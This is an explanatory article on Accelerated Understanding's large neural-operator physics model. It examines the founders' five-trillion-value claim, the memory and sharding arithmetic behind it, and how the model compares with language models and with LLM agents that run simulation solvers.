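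The formula also shows roughly how much more data a more general model needs. If the engineer lets one more number vary, such as the conductivity of the metal, s rises by 1 and halving the error takes twice as many examples. A model for many kinds of physics has a great many such numbers, so it depends on finding structure that the systems share.

### Learning the parts of an equation separately

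One way to build in shared structure is to learn physical processes one at a time and combine them afterwards. Numerical solvers have long used this idea under the name operator splitting. Burgers' equation, for example, has one term for fluid carrying itself along and another for viscosity:

∂u/∂t = −∂(u²/2)/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x²

A network that learns the whole equation at one viscosity needs retraining when ν changes. If a network learns only the first term, a program can calculate the second term with the difference formula from the rod solver and multiply it by whatever ν the user enters.

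*Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning* (2025) does this without specifying the terms in advance. Several neural operators run side by side, and training encourages them to use different derivatives of the fields so that they specialize in different processes. Another network then combines their outputs according to the physical constants.

In *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2026) specify more of the equation. They train a separate neural operator for each nonlinear term and calculate the linear terms with fixed difference formulas. The terms add up to the field's rate of change, which a standard solver integrates over time, so the user can get the state at any moment. They report better results on unfamiliar physics than with networks that learn everything at once, in tests on the Navier–Stokes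 equations for incompressible and compressible fluids. An engineer can also check each learned part against the term it represents.

The method requires someone to know which terms the equation contains. It also gives up some of the advantages of a neural operator, because the difference formulas become inaccurate on a coarse grid, as the fading ripple example showed, and the method may again need small time steps to keep the calculation stable.

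## August 2026: what is known of the company's model

Accelerated Understanding claims to have trained a general physics model on inputs of a trillion values and to have run it on inputs of five trillion. Public research on such models still relies on small grids. Nearly all the public information about the company's model comes from interviews with its two founders. By early December 2026 the company had apparently released no technical report, and no outside group seems to have published a test of the model.

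### From NVIDIA to their own company

Anandkumar joined NVIDIA in 2018, after working as a scientist at Amazon, and led a team that looked for ways to use graphics processors in advanced AI. Dastin reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented her work on neural operators at the company's annual conference in 2021. According to Anandkumar, Huang encouraged her to pursue the idea behind the new model. When she told him that AI could eat physics theorists' lunch, he replied, "I want it to eat all their lunches."

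Anandkumar and her husband, Jenik, started the company in early 2024, according to Business Standard. In slides prepared that February for a US government advisory committee, Anandkumar (2024) already outlined a foundation model for PDEs. It would train on several collections of simulations, including long three-dimensional runs, high resolutions and irregular meshes, and then be fine-tuned for particular tasks.

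In late 2024 the biotech entrepreneur Vik Bajaj met the couple for dinner in the Los Angeles area to discuss working together. Bajaj later founded Project Prometheus with Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Dastin saw a copy of the offer letter that followed the dinner. Under its terms, Anandkumar could be the public face of Prometheus, sit on its board and own its scientific vision, while Jenik would be a board observer. The couple could receive 35% of the company and a joint salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months. The letter also outlined more than $2 billion of investment. The couple kept building their own company instead. In June 2026 Prometheus raised $12 billion to automate the manufacture of complex physical systems. The offer is good evidence of the couple's reputation, but not of how well their model works.

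Anandkumar declined to discuss funding with Reuters. She said partners had supplied processor clusters to develop and run the model, but she would not name the partners. NVIDIA did not reply when Reuters asked whether it was a backer. Accelerated Understanding plans to sell to businesses before it offers anything to consumers.

### What the founders have disclosed

Reuters published one main technical figure, the five trillion values. Most of the other details come from an interview that both founders gave to the Latent Space podcast, which Summify's *Latent Space Podcast* dates to 4 September 2026. An automatic summary of that interview, Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, contains these claims:

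| Subject | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Largest input when running | 5 trillion values | Dastin, Summify |
| Largest input in training | 1 trillion values | Summify |
| Parameters | Up to 1 trillion | Summify |
| Form of the data | Three dimensions of space plus time, without compression | Summify |
| Resolution | Adjustable to suit the task | Summify |
| Training | Simulator data, PDE residuals and a curriculum | Summify |
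| Joint training | One model beats separate models of equal size | Summify |

An automatic summary is a weak source for exact wording. For example, Summify's summary uses the term "physics-informed neural networks" for the company's training method. That term usually refers to networks that solve one case at a time, whereas a general model built from neural operators would be closer to the physics-informed neural operator of 2021. The words "up to" also leave open whether the version with a trillion parameters is the one that handled five trillion values.

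Sify, a technology news site, points out that the five-trillion figure comes from the company's own testing, not an independent benchmark. The figure measures input size, not accuracy. A neural operator accepts a finer grid without retraining, so even the small Fourier network of 2020 would run on five trillion values given enough memory, though its predictions might be poor. The company's test is therefore evidence of impressive engineering but does not yet show that the model gets the physics right.

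### What five trillion values could be

A grid with 1,500 points in each of four dimensions has about 5.06 trillion points, so one value at each point would match the company's figure. But most industrial problems involve several fields. With temperature, pressure and three components of velocity, 1,000 points in each dimension are enough to reach five trillion values.

In the Latent Space interview, Anandkumar based her estimate of hundreds of billions to a trillion values on "a few hundred grid points" in each dimension. The estimate holds only at the upper end of "a few hundred". With five fields, 300 points in each dimension give 40 billion values, and a trillion values would require about 670 points.

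It is also unclear whether the five trillion values are the input, the output or both. Suppose an engineer supplies the starting state of a block of air, with five fields and 1,000 points along each side. That input has five billion values. If the model then predicts the state at 1,000 moments, its output has five trillion, a thousand times as many. A network can also copy the starting state along the time axis so that the input has the same shape as the output, in which case both have five trillion values.

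The model treats time as a fourth dimension, which suggests that it predicts a whole period at once instead of step by step in a rollout. In the 2020 tests at low viscosity, predicting the whole period beat a rollout only when the training set had 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. If the same holds for a general model, the company would need a great many simulations to benefit.

The step from one trillion values in training to five trillion afterwards could mean several things too:

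- The grid is finer. Five times as many points in four dimensions means only about 1.5 times as many in each, which is a modest form of zero-shot super-resolution.
- The simulation runs for longer. The model then has to predict later moments than any in its training data.
- The region is larger. This can cause trouble for a plain Fourier layer, because its weights belong to waves that fit a certain number of times into the region.

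A Fourier layer trained on one region can give wrong results on a larger one. In a one-metre iron rod, the tenth wave has humps ten centimetres wide and keeps 0.256 of its height after a minute. In a two-metre rod, the tenth wave has humps 20 centimetres wide and should keep 0.711. A layer trained on the short rod would still multiply its height by 0.256. A designer can correct this by tying each weight to a physical wavelength, but the architecture does not do so automatically.

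### Memory for a single layer

At two bytes per value, a common precision in AI, the 5.06 trillion input values take up about ten terabytes. The lifting step of a neural operator needs more memory, because it turns the values at each point into many channels and the network has to hold all of them at once. The table is based on an assumed 64 channels, as in some of the 2020 experiments, and on processors with 200 gigabytes of memory each, roughly what a high-end AI processor has.

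| | One field, 1,500 points per dimension | Five fields, 1,000 points per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 5.06 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Input | 10.1 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
| One layer with 64 channels | 648 terabytes | 128 terabytes |
| Processors needed to hold that layer | 3,240 | 640 |

The two inputs are almost the same size, but the hidden layers differ fivefold because the number of channels is set per grid point, not per input value. So the hardware needed for the company's test depends heavily on whether it counted grid points or input values. A real program would also need memory for a layer's output alongside its input, which could double these figures. Fewer channels or lower precision would reduce them.

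Training a network takes more memory than running it, because the gradients depend on each layer's values and the program has to keep those values or compute them again later. When the finished network makes a prediction, the program can discard each layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them. Storing the values of four layers on a grid of a trillion points would take 512 terabytes. This may be why the company's largest training input is a fifth the size of its largest input after training.

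The parameters need much less memory. A trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, the memory of ten processors, although training needs several times more for gradients and other running totals. Designers of most large networks worry about where to put the weights, but here a single hidden layer on the larger grid would take more than 300 times as much memory as all the weights together.

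A standard Fourier network could have this many parameters. With M frequencies in each of four dimensions, n channels and L layers, it has about

L × M⁴ × n²

weights. Four layers, 64 channels and 88 frequencies per dimension give 0.98 trillion. The same formula gave 268 million weights for one layer with 16 frequencies per dimension, so the jump to a trillion comes mainly from making each dimension five and a half times as detailed. The company has not said that its model has this form.

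### How processors share one field

According to Summify, one of the company's data samples is too large for a single accelerator (an AI processor) and even for a node, a machine that usually contains several accelerators. The company therefore built its own sharding system. It has not explained how the system works, but a neural operator's structure largely determines which parts are easy to split.

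The lifting step, multiplication by the matrix W and the nonlinear step are the easiest to divide among processors. At each point they use only the values at that point, so each processor can work on its own part of the grid without exchanging data with the others.

Local filters need a little communication between processors. Suppose each processor holds a block with 200 points in each of the four dimensions, and a filter reaches one point in every direction. A processor can compute nearly all of its block alone, but at the edges it needs values from its neighbours. These amount to about 4% of the values it already holds.

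A Fourier transform is harder because every wave depends on the whole field, but a program can transform a grid along one dimension at a time. For example, two processors might share four temperature readings from the rod, taken at two places and two moments. The Fourier transform of two numbers is their sum and their difference.

| | Left end | Right end | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
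| Processor A, first moment | 10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Processor B, second moment | 14 | 16 | 30 | −2 |

Each processor can do the spatial transform for its own moment independently. The transform in time requires values from both moments, so the processors exchange results. A takes the two sums and B takes the two differences. A then computes 30 + 30 = 60 and 30 − 30 = 0, while B computes −10 + (−2) = −12 and −10 − (−2) = −8. Those four numbers are the complete transform, computed without either processor holding all four readings.

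The same method works for a field of 1,500 points in each dimension. If 100 processors share one channel, each holds 15 moments in time, or about 100 gigabytes. Each processor transforms its moments along the three spatial dimensions. The processors must then exchange almost all their data, about ten terabytes in total, to bring all 1,500 moments together for the transform in time. The inverse transform requires a second exchange, and the whole process happens for each of the 64 channels.

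A Fourier layer can avoid most of that traffic because it discards the high frequencies anyway. If it keeps 88 of the 1,500 frequencies in each spatial dimension, only about one value in 5,000 remains after the spatial transform, so the processors exchange about two gigabytes per channel instead of ten terabytes. The learned matrices are also easy to divide among the processors, because each frequency uses only its own matrix and a processor needs only the matrices for the frequencies it has received.

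This saving depends on keeping few frequencies, which is also the design's main weakness. To capture fine detail, a network has to send more data or use some other method. A mixture of global layers and local filters, like the one in FourCastNet 3, would suit a very large physics model because the local filters need very little communication.

Researchers had already shown that the general approach works. In 2022, Thomas Grady and colleagues split the data and weights of a Fourier neural operator across up to 512 graphics processors and predicted changing fields with more than 2.6 billion values. Accelerated Understanding's figure is about 1,900 times as large, but the claim is more believable because the work extends a known method.

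### Large meshes without huge clusters

Other groups have tried to fit larger problems onto less hardware. In many existing designs, the memory of a single processor limits the size of the mesh. Zhong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *PGD-NO*, address this limit for the detailed meshes that engineers use for industrial parts. Their neural operator first analyses the part's shape and condenses it into a set of tokens. It then uses attention over those tokens to compute the solution at each point, so memory use grows only in proportion to mesh size. They report training on meshes with more than ten million points, where they say existing designs typically run out of memory.

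At least one other design goes further. Emmi AI (2025), a company that builds AI for engineering simulation, reports that its Transformer model, AB-UPT, handles nine million cells on a vehicle or aircraft surface and 140 million in the surrounding air on a single graphics processor. Emmi AI describes the earlier model behind AB-UPT both as a "Universal Physics Transformer" and as a framework for scaling neural operators, so the terms "Transformer" and "neural operator" can both apply to the same design.

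These counts are hard to compare with five trillion because a network that condenses its input can produce outputs in batches, as many as the user has time for. DeepONet, the extreme case, could use readings from 100 sensors to predict the temperature at five trillion places on one processor by working through them in turn. Those predictions would contain no more information than the 100 readings and the network's training provide.

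The company's claim is more demanding if the model takes in trillions of different measurements and lets each one affect the whole prediction. Summify contrasts the company's approach with video models, which often average neighbouring pixels or group them into patches. Keeping every value preserves small details that might matter, such as a thin crack or a narrow hot spot, but it uses a lot of memory on smooth regions where a coarse grid would be just as good. Conventional solvers often use a fine mesh only where the field changes quickly, and Zhong and colleagues and Emmi AI both work with the kinds of meshes engineers already use. It is unclear whether the company's model can use such meshes, although irregular meshes were part of Anandkumar's plan in 2024.

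### Choosing the resolution

The founders do not expect customers to use trillions of values for every question. A coarse run is enough to compare early designs, according to Summify, and the full size is for the most complex problems.

A grid with 125 points in each of four dimensions has about 244 million points, while one with 1,000 in each has a trillion. An engineer could try 4,096 designs on the coarse grid with about as much computation as one run on the fine grid, then use the fine grid to check the few best.

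This works only if coarse runs rank the designs correctly. On a computer chip 15 millimetres wide, 125 points across would be 120 micrometres apart, so a hot spot 50 micrometres wide could fall between them. With 1,500 points, the spacing would be ten micrometres, which would easily capture the hot spot. But advanced chips have something like 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so each grid square would still cover about 10,000 of them. A uniform grid of five trillion values therefore cannot show both a whole chip and its transistors. The engineer would have to give the model average properties for each square or study a much smaller piece of the chip.

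In 2024 slides, Anandkumar claimed that a physics-informed neural operator "perfectly learns physical effects at all scales", and showed a network trained on a 64 by 64 grid and run at 256 by 256. "Perfectly" is too strong, since such networks still had an error of about 6% on chaotic flow in the 2021 tests. The company may well have reduced errors on unfamiliar grids by training at many resolutions, which its curriculum would naturally involve.

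### Training on simulations and equations

At two bytes per value, a training example of a trillion values takes up two terabytes. Four such examples would contain about as many values as the Well, a public collection of simulations, and a thousand would fill two petabytes.

The company uses numerical simulators to generate its training data, so it can make as much as its computing power allows. Fine simulations take far more computation than coarse ones. In many solvers, going from 125 to 1,000 points along each side of a block multiplies the computation by about 4,000. If the coarse simulation took a minute, the fine one would take nearly three days on the same machine.

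The founders' answer is a curriculum that starts with simpler equations and lower resolutions, which would also ease the memory problem. On the grid with 125 points in each dimension, four layers of 64 channels take up about 125 gigabytes, which fits on one large processor. The company could begin training on many examples at once, one per processor, and split single examples across the cluster only near the end. The earlier experiments with mixed resolutions and simplified physics support both parts of the curriculum, though at a much smaller scale.

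The company also trains directly on the PDE residual. The founders argue that this feedback is much denser than the human ratings used to train language models, and that it lets the model improve beyond the quality of its original data. The feedback is clearly much denser, since a person rating a chatbot's answer may give only one score, whereas a prediction at a trillion points has a residual at each point, showing where the errors are. Errors at neighbouring points are usually correlated, though, so the residuals provide less information than a trillion independent measurements would.

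The model can surpass its training data, as with the smaller physics-informed operators, because the equation can correct a coarse simulator's errors. But physical laws can only partly close the gap between simulation and reality, although Summify presents them as a way to close it. Suppose a simulator assumes that two layers of a chip touch perfectly, when in the real chip a tiny gap between them slows the heat. If the residual uses the same assumption, a model can match every simulation, satisfy the equation exactly and still predict too low a temperature. Only measurements from real chips would reveal the mistake.

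### One model against several

The most interesting scientific claim is that a single model trained on several areas of physics does better than models of the same size each trained on one area. The founders tested the idea on semiconductors, energy and aerospace because these fields look so different. Summify attributes the benefit to shared principles, such as that energy is conserved and that causes come before effects.

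The equation that describes heat in the rod also describes how impurity atoms spread through hot silicon during chip manufacturing. The constant α has a different meaning and a very different size, but sharp peaks flatten out in the same way. A network that has learned this from heat should therefore need fewer examples to learn how impurities spread. It is harder to see what the spread of impurities has in common with the shock wave in front of a supersonic aircraft.

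The comparison also depends on what the company held equal. Suppose it had 1,000 simulations from each of the three fields. Each separate model would train on 1,000 and the joint model on 3,000. If every model made the same number of passes through its data, the joint model would receive three times as much training as each separate model, and might perform better for that reason alone. On the other hand, the three separate models together would have three times as many parameters as the joint model, so a tie would be a good result for a business that wants to maintain one model instead of three.

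No public experiment includes a clean test of this kind at any scale, so even one table of errors from the company would be valuable. It would need to list each field separately, since a lower average error could hide a higher error in one field.

The founders expect scaling to improve physics models much as it has improved language models. Latent Space wrote the day after the launch that this area of AI "resists the scaling ideas" common elsewhere, because public data are scarce and the inputs are so large. Simulators ease the data shortage, and sharding makes large inputs possible, but neither guarantees that a bigger model will be more accurate, as the shallow-water test of large Fourier networks showed.

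### The undisclosed design

The central open question about the architecture is what kind of layer it uses. The name "neural operator" does not settle this, and the company has not said. Its other claims narrow the choice somewhat. Comparing every pair of points is infeasible at five trillion values. If the model avoids patches, it differs from the first FourCastNet, which mixed patches with a Fourier transform. Fourier layers, local filters, multipole methods and forms of attention that need less computation all remain possible.

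A plain Fourier network seems unlikely, even though it could reach a trillion parameters. If it kept 88 of 1,500 frequencies in each dimension, its matrices would act on only about one in 84,000 of the wave combinations the grid can represent. The rest would depend on the pointwise and nonlinear steps, which have little control over fine detail. Processing five trillion values this way would make little sense unless the fine detail hardly mattered. The company also has to handle different lists of variables, and Anandkumar and her colleagues designed attention between whole fields for that purpose in 2024. A combination of several layer types is the most plausible guess.

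Anandkumar's recent research makes it harder to infer the design from her past work. In Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems*, she explains that researchers can adapt architectures from computer vision and language to continuous physics without having to invent new ones. Reuters reports that the company abandoned the Transformer, but its model could still use some form of attention.

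Several other basic facts also appear to be missing from the public record:

- which simulators and equations the company used, how many simulations it ran, and how it divided them among the fields
- the model's error on any problem, at any resolution
- results on public test sets, or against a strong numerical solver
- the number of processors that a run with five trillion values needs, how long it takes and what it costs

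The last of these matters even if the model is very fast. A run that occupied 3,240 processors for one minute would use 54 processor-hours. That could be worthwhile if the alternative were a month on a supercomputer, but wasteful if a good solver with a well-chosen mesh gave the same answer on one machine.

There is little evidence from customers so far. In October 2026 Anandkumar told Business Standard that the company was working with chip makers on new designs and on problems that come with smaller chips, such as overheating. She declined to name them. The article also mentions that weather agencies have adopted her AI model, but this almost certainly refers to FourCastNet. Her slides from February 2024 describe an AI weather model already running at the European weather centre, two and a half years before the company unveiled its own model. The catheter mentioned in the article also came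 from her earlier university research.

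## How the model differs from ChatGPT and Claude

An engineer who wants to know whether a new chip will overheat could ask Claude or use Accelerated Understanding's model. Claude would accept a typed question, perhaps with a drawing attached. The physics model needs fields as input, such as the heat each part of the chip gives off, and returns the temperature throughout the chip.

| | ChatGPT and Claude | Accelerated Understanding's model |
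|---|---|---|
| Input | Tokens, from text, code or images | Sampled values of physical fields |
| Output | One token after another | Fields, apparently for a whole period at once |
| Training | Next-token prediction, human ratings, tasks with checkable answers | Simulations and PDE residuals |
| Largest input | About a million tokens | Five trillion values, by the company's account |
| Main gap | Cannot take in a very large field directly | No sign that it can read a question, derive a formula or explain a result |

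### Training, output and checking

Language models learn in stages. In the first, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss is −ln p, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Later stages score whole answers. People choose which of two answers they prefer, or, in reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, a program checks the result.

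The founders say that the PDE residual gives denser feedback than human ratings. That is true of the later stages of training a language model, but in the first stage the language model also gets a score for every token. The more important difference is that next-token prediction rewards matching what people wrote, including their mistakes, while the residual rewards satisfying an equation.

A language model runs its network once for each token and feeds that token back in, so a 1,000-token answer is a rollout of 1,000 steps. An early mistake can cause more mistakes later. A physics model that predicts a whole period in one pass avoids this problem. However, a language model can use more steps for a harder question by writing out its reasoning first. A standard neural operator does the same amount of computation for a calm flow as for a turbulent one on the same grid.

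Anandkumar told Business Standard that current language models cannot simulate what will happen in an experiment. She said her model gives "directional feedback" on how to improve an idea, by which she probably meant gradients like those that guided the catheter design. A language model can also suggest a change to the catheter's ridges, but it has no built-in way to calculate how the bacteria would respond to a ridge one micrometre higher.

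Engineers can check a predicted field against the governing equation, a solver or a laboratory measurement. Users can run code written by a language model, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, but a paragraph of advice needs a knowledgeable reader. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. Similarly, a field with a low residual, meaning that it nearly satisfies the governing equation, can still be wrong if the equation is wrong.

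### Five million times the capacity

Dastin reported that five trillion pieces of data are about five million times what Anthropic's and Google's flagship models can typically take in, like reading *War and Peace* five million times in one sitting. The ratio is five trillion values divided by a million tokens.

A million tokens was still a typical limit in late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a context length of one million tokens for that model, and LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists the same figure for Fable 5.2, released in November. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SubQ, a Transformer from the company Subquadratic, can process 12 million tokens, which would reduce the ratio to about 420,000. If the five trillion values were the physics model's output, they should be compared with Fable 5.1's output limit of 128,000 tokens, and the ratio would rise to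 39 million.

The larger problem is that a sampled temperature, unlike a word, often adds very little information, because the temperature at one point of the rod is usually close to the temperature a millimetre away. After a minute, heat flow has shrunk every wave beyond the thirtieth by a factor of more than 200,000. About 30 numbers then describe the temperature curve almost perfectly, so going from 100 thermometers to a million would make the context 10,000 times as long but give the model almost no new information about the rod.

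Words are partly predictable too, but a single word can reverse the meaning of a page. If "not" were missing from a contract that says the supplier is "not liable", a reader could not recover it by interpolating from the words around it.

Five trillion values would make a 4K film two hours and twenty minutes long, at 24 pictures a second, with about 8.3 million pixels per picture and three colour values per pixel. Streaming services compress such a film a few hundredfold with little visible loss, because most pixels resemble their neighbours and barely change from one picture to the next. Storing five trillion values is therefore ordinary, but a neural network that processes all of them together and predicts the physics correctly would be unusual. In a turbulent flow, many more of the values carry new information than in a film or a warm rod, so the company's large inputs may well be useful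 there.

The ratio also depends on the task. If someone typed temperatures into Claude at about four tokens per reading, a million tokens would hold 250,000 readings, enough for a cube with 63 points along each side. The physics model can take in about 20 million times as many readings, but as far as anyone outside the company knows, it cannot read text.

The gap is much smaller inside the network. GPT-3, an older language model with a published design, turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers, so a million tokens become about 12 billion numbers. If the physics data has five fields, five trillion values fit on a grid of a trillion points. A physics network with 64 channels on that grid has to hold 64 trillion numbers. That is about 5,000 times as many as in GPT-3, or a thousandth of the difference in the headline.

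Language models can also work with more material than fits in their context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a coding agent that keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the older windows. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that the earlier method, repeated summarizing, could lose details such as why a repair had failed.

### Would all the world's computers be enough?

Anandkumar told Latent Space that all of the world's compute would not be enough for a Transformer with inputs of hundreds of billions to a trillion values. Rough arithmetic can test this claim.

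At five trillion values, full attention makes 2.5 × 10²⁵ comparisons in each layer. A fast Fourier transform of the same data takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps (N log N, or five trillion times 42), roughly a hundred billion times fewer.

Now take a trillion values and a small network with four layers and 64 channels. Scoring one pair and mixing in its value takes about 256 arithmetic operations, so one prediction with full attention takes 10²⁷. A high-end AI processor can do something like 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose that the world had ten million of them and that they all worked on this one problem at full speed:

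| Task, with a trillion values | Time |
|---|---|
| One prediction with full attention, on ten million processors | 28 hours |
| Training with full attention on 1,000 examples, ten rounds, on ten million processors | 97 years |
| One prediction with Fourier layers, on a single processor | About two minutes |

The training figure assumes each example takes three times as much arithmetic as a prediction, because the program also has to calculate gradients. The last row counts only arithmetic. The data would not fit on one processor, and moving them between processors would add time.

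Taken literally, the statement is too strong for a single prediction, which would take an enormous amount of computing but would be possible. At five trillion values, one prediction would occupy all ten million processors for a month. The statement is right in practice for training, which would occupy the same processors for nearly four years even at 200 billion values.

### Cheaper attention and its price

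No sensible designer would use full attention at this scale, however, and there are several ways to avoid it.

Patches reduce the number of tokens. On a grid with 1,500 points in each of four dimensions, patches with 15 points along each side leave 100 million tokens and 10¹⁶ pairs, about 2.6 billion times fewer pairs than without patches. If each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, one layer takes about 45 processor-hours, which a cluster could finish in minutes. But each token represents 50,625 values with only 4,096 numbers, so small details may be lost. Berner and colleagues also note that predictions can jump where patches meet.

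Linear attention changes the order of the calculation. In ordinary attention, the point x has a query q(x), each point y has a key k(y) and a value v(y), and a nonlinear formula called softmax turns the match between query and key into a weight. *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?* (2025) shows that without softmax the layer is simply

output at x = ∫ [q(x) · k(y)] v(y) dy

Since q(x) does not depend on y, the program can move it outside the integral. It combines all the keys and values into a table once, then applies every query to that table. If each key and value has 64 entries, the table is 64 by 64. For five trillion values, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ multiplications per layer.

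Linear attention has to represent the entire field in a table of 4,096 numbers, and it is worse than softmax at picking out one important point. If three points have scores of 10, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9998, while weights in proportion to the scores give it 0.91. The difference hardly matters with three points, but with a trillion, the many small weights can add up to more than the weight of the important point.

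Other designs compare only selected pairs, as SubQ does, or replace attention with a compact memory. *ATLAS, a transformer-like architecture, can process a context window* describes a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that stores what it reads in a trainable memory and can handle ten million tokens. This model is unrelated to the weather model Atlas. According to the article, simpler memories that compress earlier input into a single list of numbers may lose relevant information over a long input.

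Compression may do less harm in physics than this suggests. In *Lost in Latent Space*, presented at a 2025 conference, members of Polymathic AI tested models that predict a compressed version of a field. Accuracy held up surprisingly well even with thousandfold compression, which weakens Accelerated Understanding's claim that avoiding compression is an advantage. Compressing five trillion values a thousandfold leaves five billion, which a Transformer could handle if they were grouped into patches. The study does not rule out problems in which a very small detail decides the outcome, and the company's claim is most plausible for those.

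### Attention as a neural operator

Attention can itself be written as a kernel integral. With softmax included, it is

output at x = ∫ w(x, y) v(y) dy

w(x, y) = exp(q(x) · k(y)) / ∫ exp(q(x) · k(z)) dz

The first line has the same form as the integral in the neural operators of 2020, with w in place of the learned kernel κ. The second line makes the weights for each x add up to one. After training, a Fourier layer uses the same kernel for every input, but in attention the kernel depends on the values at x and y, so a hot spot can change which parts of the rod influence each other.

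Kovachki and colleagues proved that attention is a special case of a neural operator layer, because replacing the integrals with sums over sample points gives the standard attention formula. *Continuum Attention for Neural Operators* (Calvello, Kovachki and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention on samples approximates the continuous version, and that neural operators built from it have the universal approximation property. When the samples are unevenly spaced, the sums need quadrature weights, as in any kernel integral layer.

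Kovachki and colleagues treat a sentence as a function whose value at each position is a word. Adding words without changing the meaning then corresponds to sampling the function more finely. The analogy helps explain the mathematics but is limited, because nothing lies halfway between "the" and "cat". Between two thermometers reading 40 and 42 degrees, there is a real temperature, probably near 41, that a better instrument could measure. Discretization convergence, the property neural operators are designed to have, is therefore valuable for fields but has little meaning for text.

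Anandkumar lists a "Transformer Neural Operator" among the designs in the neural-operator family, so her company's model and ChatGPT could in principle use layers of the same mathematical type. The two differ in design and in how much computation they need. Calvello and colleagues found that attention over every point takes too much computation in two or more dimensions, and they also used patches. Their patches remain functions instead of fixed lists of numbers, so the network can still accept different grids, although each patch needs enough samples to represent the field inside it.

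### Ideas, experiments and calculations

The founders also base their case for a physics model on what language models cannot do. In her essay, Anandkumar argues that science has plenty of ideas and too little time and money to test them, so "it does not help if AI gives you a vastly bigger haystack". In her talk *AI that connects the digital and physical worlds*, she says language models may help to generate ideas but "cannot attack the hard part of science", which is simulating the physics.

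Suppose that one idea in 1,000 works and each experiment takes a day. If a language model produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the laboratory still needs 1,000 days of work for each success. A simulator that keeps the good idea and rejects 99% of the bad ones cuts this to about 11 days. This is a strong argument for simulation, but it assumes that the language model's ideas are no better than anyone else's. If one in 100 of them works, the laboratory needs only 100 days for each success, even without a simulator.

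Language models have also become very good at calculating. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49, at an average cost of $2.33 each. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then found the error in the expert's solution. Without web access it still solved 46.

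One of the problems concerns air or water flowing over a flat plate at a Reynolds number of 160,000. The expected method was to set up a three-dimensional grid, solve the Navier–Stokes equations numerically and measure the width of the streaks that form near the plate. Astra solved this problem correctly on a machine with two virtual processors and four gigabytes of memory. The only problem it missed required working backward from a given curve to a differential equation that would produce it, and no other model solved that problem either.

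Twelve language models also scored above 95% on the quantum field theory calculations in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026). For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check the tests and found that earlier low scores were often misleading. GPT-5.6-Sol's reported score on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, was 32%. After the physicists repaired or removed faulty questions and worked out their own answers, it was 87.5%. The two scores cover different selections of questions, but the model scored 83% on the audited questions with their original wording, so most of the gap came from the grading.

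Anandkumar's early 2026 essay also discusses the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. She wrote that humans had so far done the symbolic analysis, and asked whether AI could learn to do both the analysis and the simulation. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents had solved the problem by September. The proof settles a general question about the equations, but it does not give an engineer the pressure on a particular wing.

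### Language models that run solvers

A language model can write a program to simulate physics instead of simulating it inside its own network. Claude could write the simple rod solver described earlier in a dozen lines, run its 28 time steps in a fraction of a second and read the result.

*Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews dozens of more ambitious systems. Foam-Agent sets up and runs simulations in the fluid-dynamics program OpenFOAM from plain-English requests, building the mesh and fixing its own mistakes. CodePDE writes several solvers for the same equation, fixes those that crash and keeps the one that performs best. AI CFD Scientist carries out a whole study, from changing the simulation code to drafting a paper with citations. In another system, a language model proposes new shapes, which conventional flow and heat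 solvers then score.

These systems test ideas as well as generate them, which answers Anandkumar's objection, taken literally. A neural operator's speed advantage can shrink greatly against an efficient solver, as the 2020 Fourier network's did, but writing such a solver for a particular problem used to take an expert. If a language model can do that work cheaply, more engineers will have a fast conventional alternative, which may also weaken the case for neural operators.

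A language model that runs a solver is still limited by the solver's speed. If each simulation takes half an hour, as it does for the catheter, a thousand designs take 500 processor-hours whether a person or a language model wrote the code. A large turbulent flow may need a supercomputer. A trained neural operator could give approximate answers in seconds, an advantage that progress in language models has not removed. Language models and neural operators also work well together. A language model could turn an engineer's request into input fields, run the neural operator on a thousand designs and send the best few to a conventional solver. OpInf-LLM, a system described by Wan and colleagues, already does something similar with simplified models that it fits to simulation data.

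Chandra and colleagues are cautious about agents' ability to do research as a whole. They write that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, are poor at switching to a better question when the first proves too hard, and tend to propose problems that physicists find uninteresting. They report this from experience rather than measurement. These observations don't suggest that a better simulator would fix these weaknesses, because choosing a question worth simulating is a different skill.

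### World models trained on video

Several companies, including start-ups led by the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, are building world models, which are meant to understand physical space better than models trained on text. Many world models learn from video, which is plentiful and shows how objects move, fall and collide. But video leaves out much of what an engineer needs, such as the stress inside a glass just before it breaks, and an ordinary camera does not record pressure or temperature. Dastin describes Accelerated Understanding as betting on a model that can predict phenomena too small or hidden for the eye to see.

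According to Summify, the founders also object that world models often assume a fixed resolution, which is adequate for a convincing picture but not for a precise design. For a robot picking up a cup, though, a camera's view may be more useful than the air pressure at a trillion points. The company also hopes to supply robotics firms, where it will compete directly with world models.

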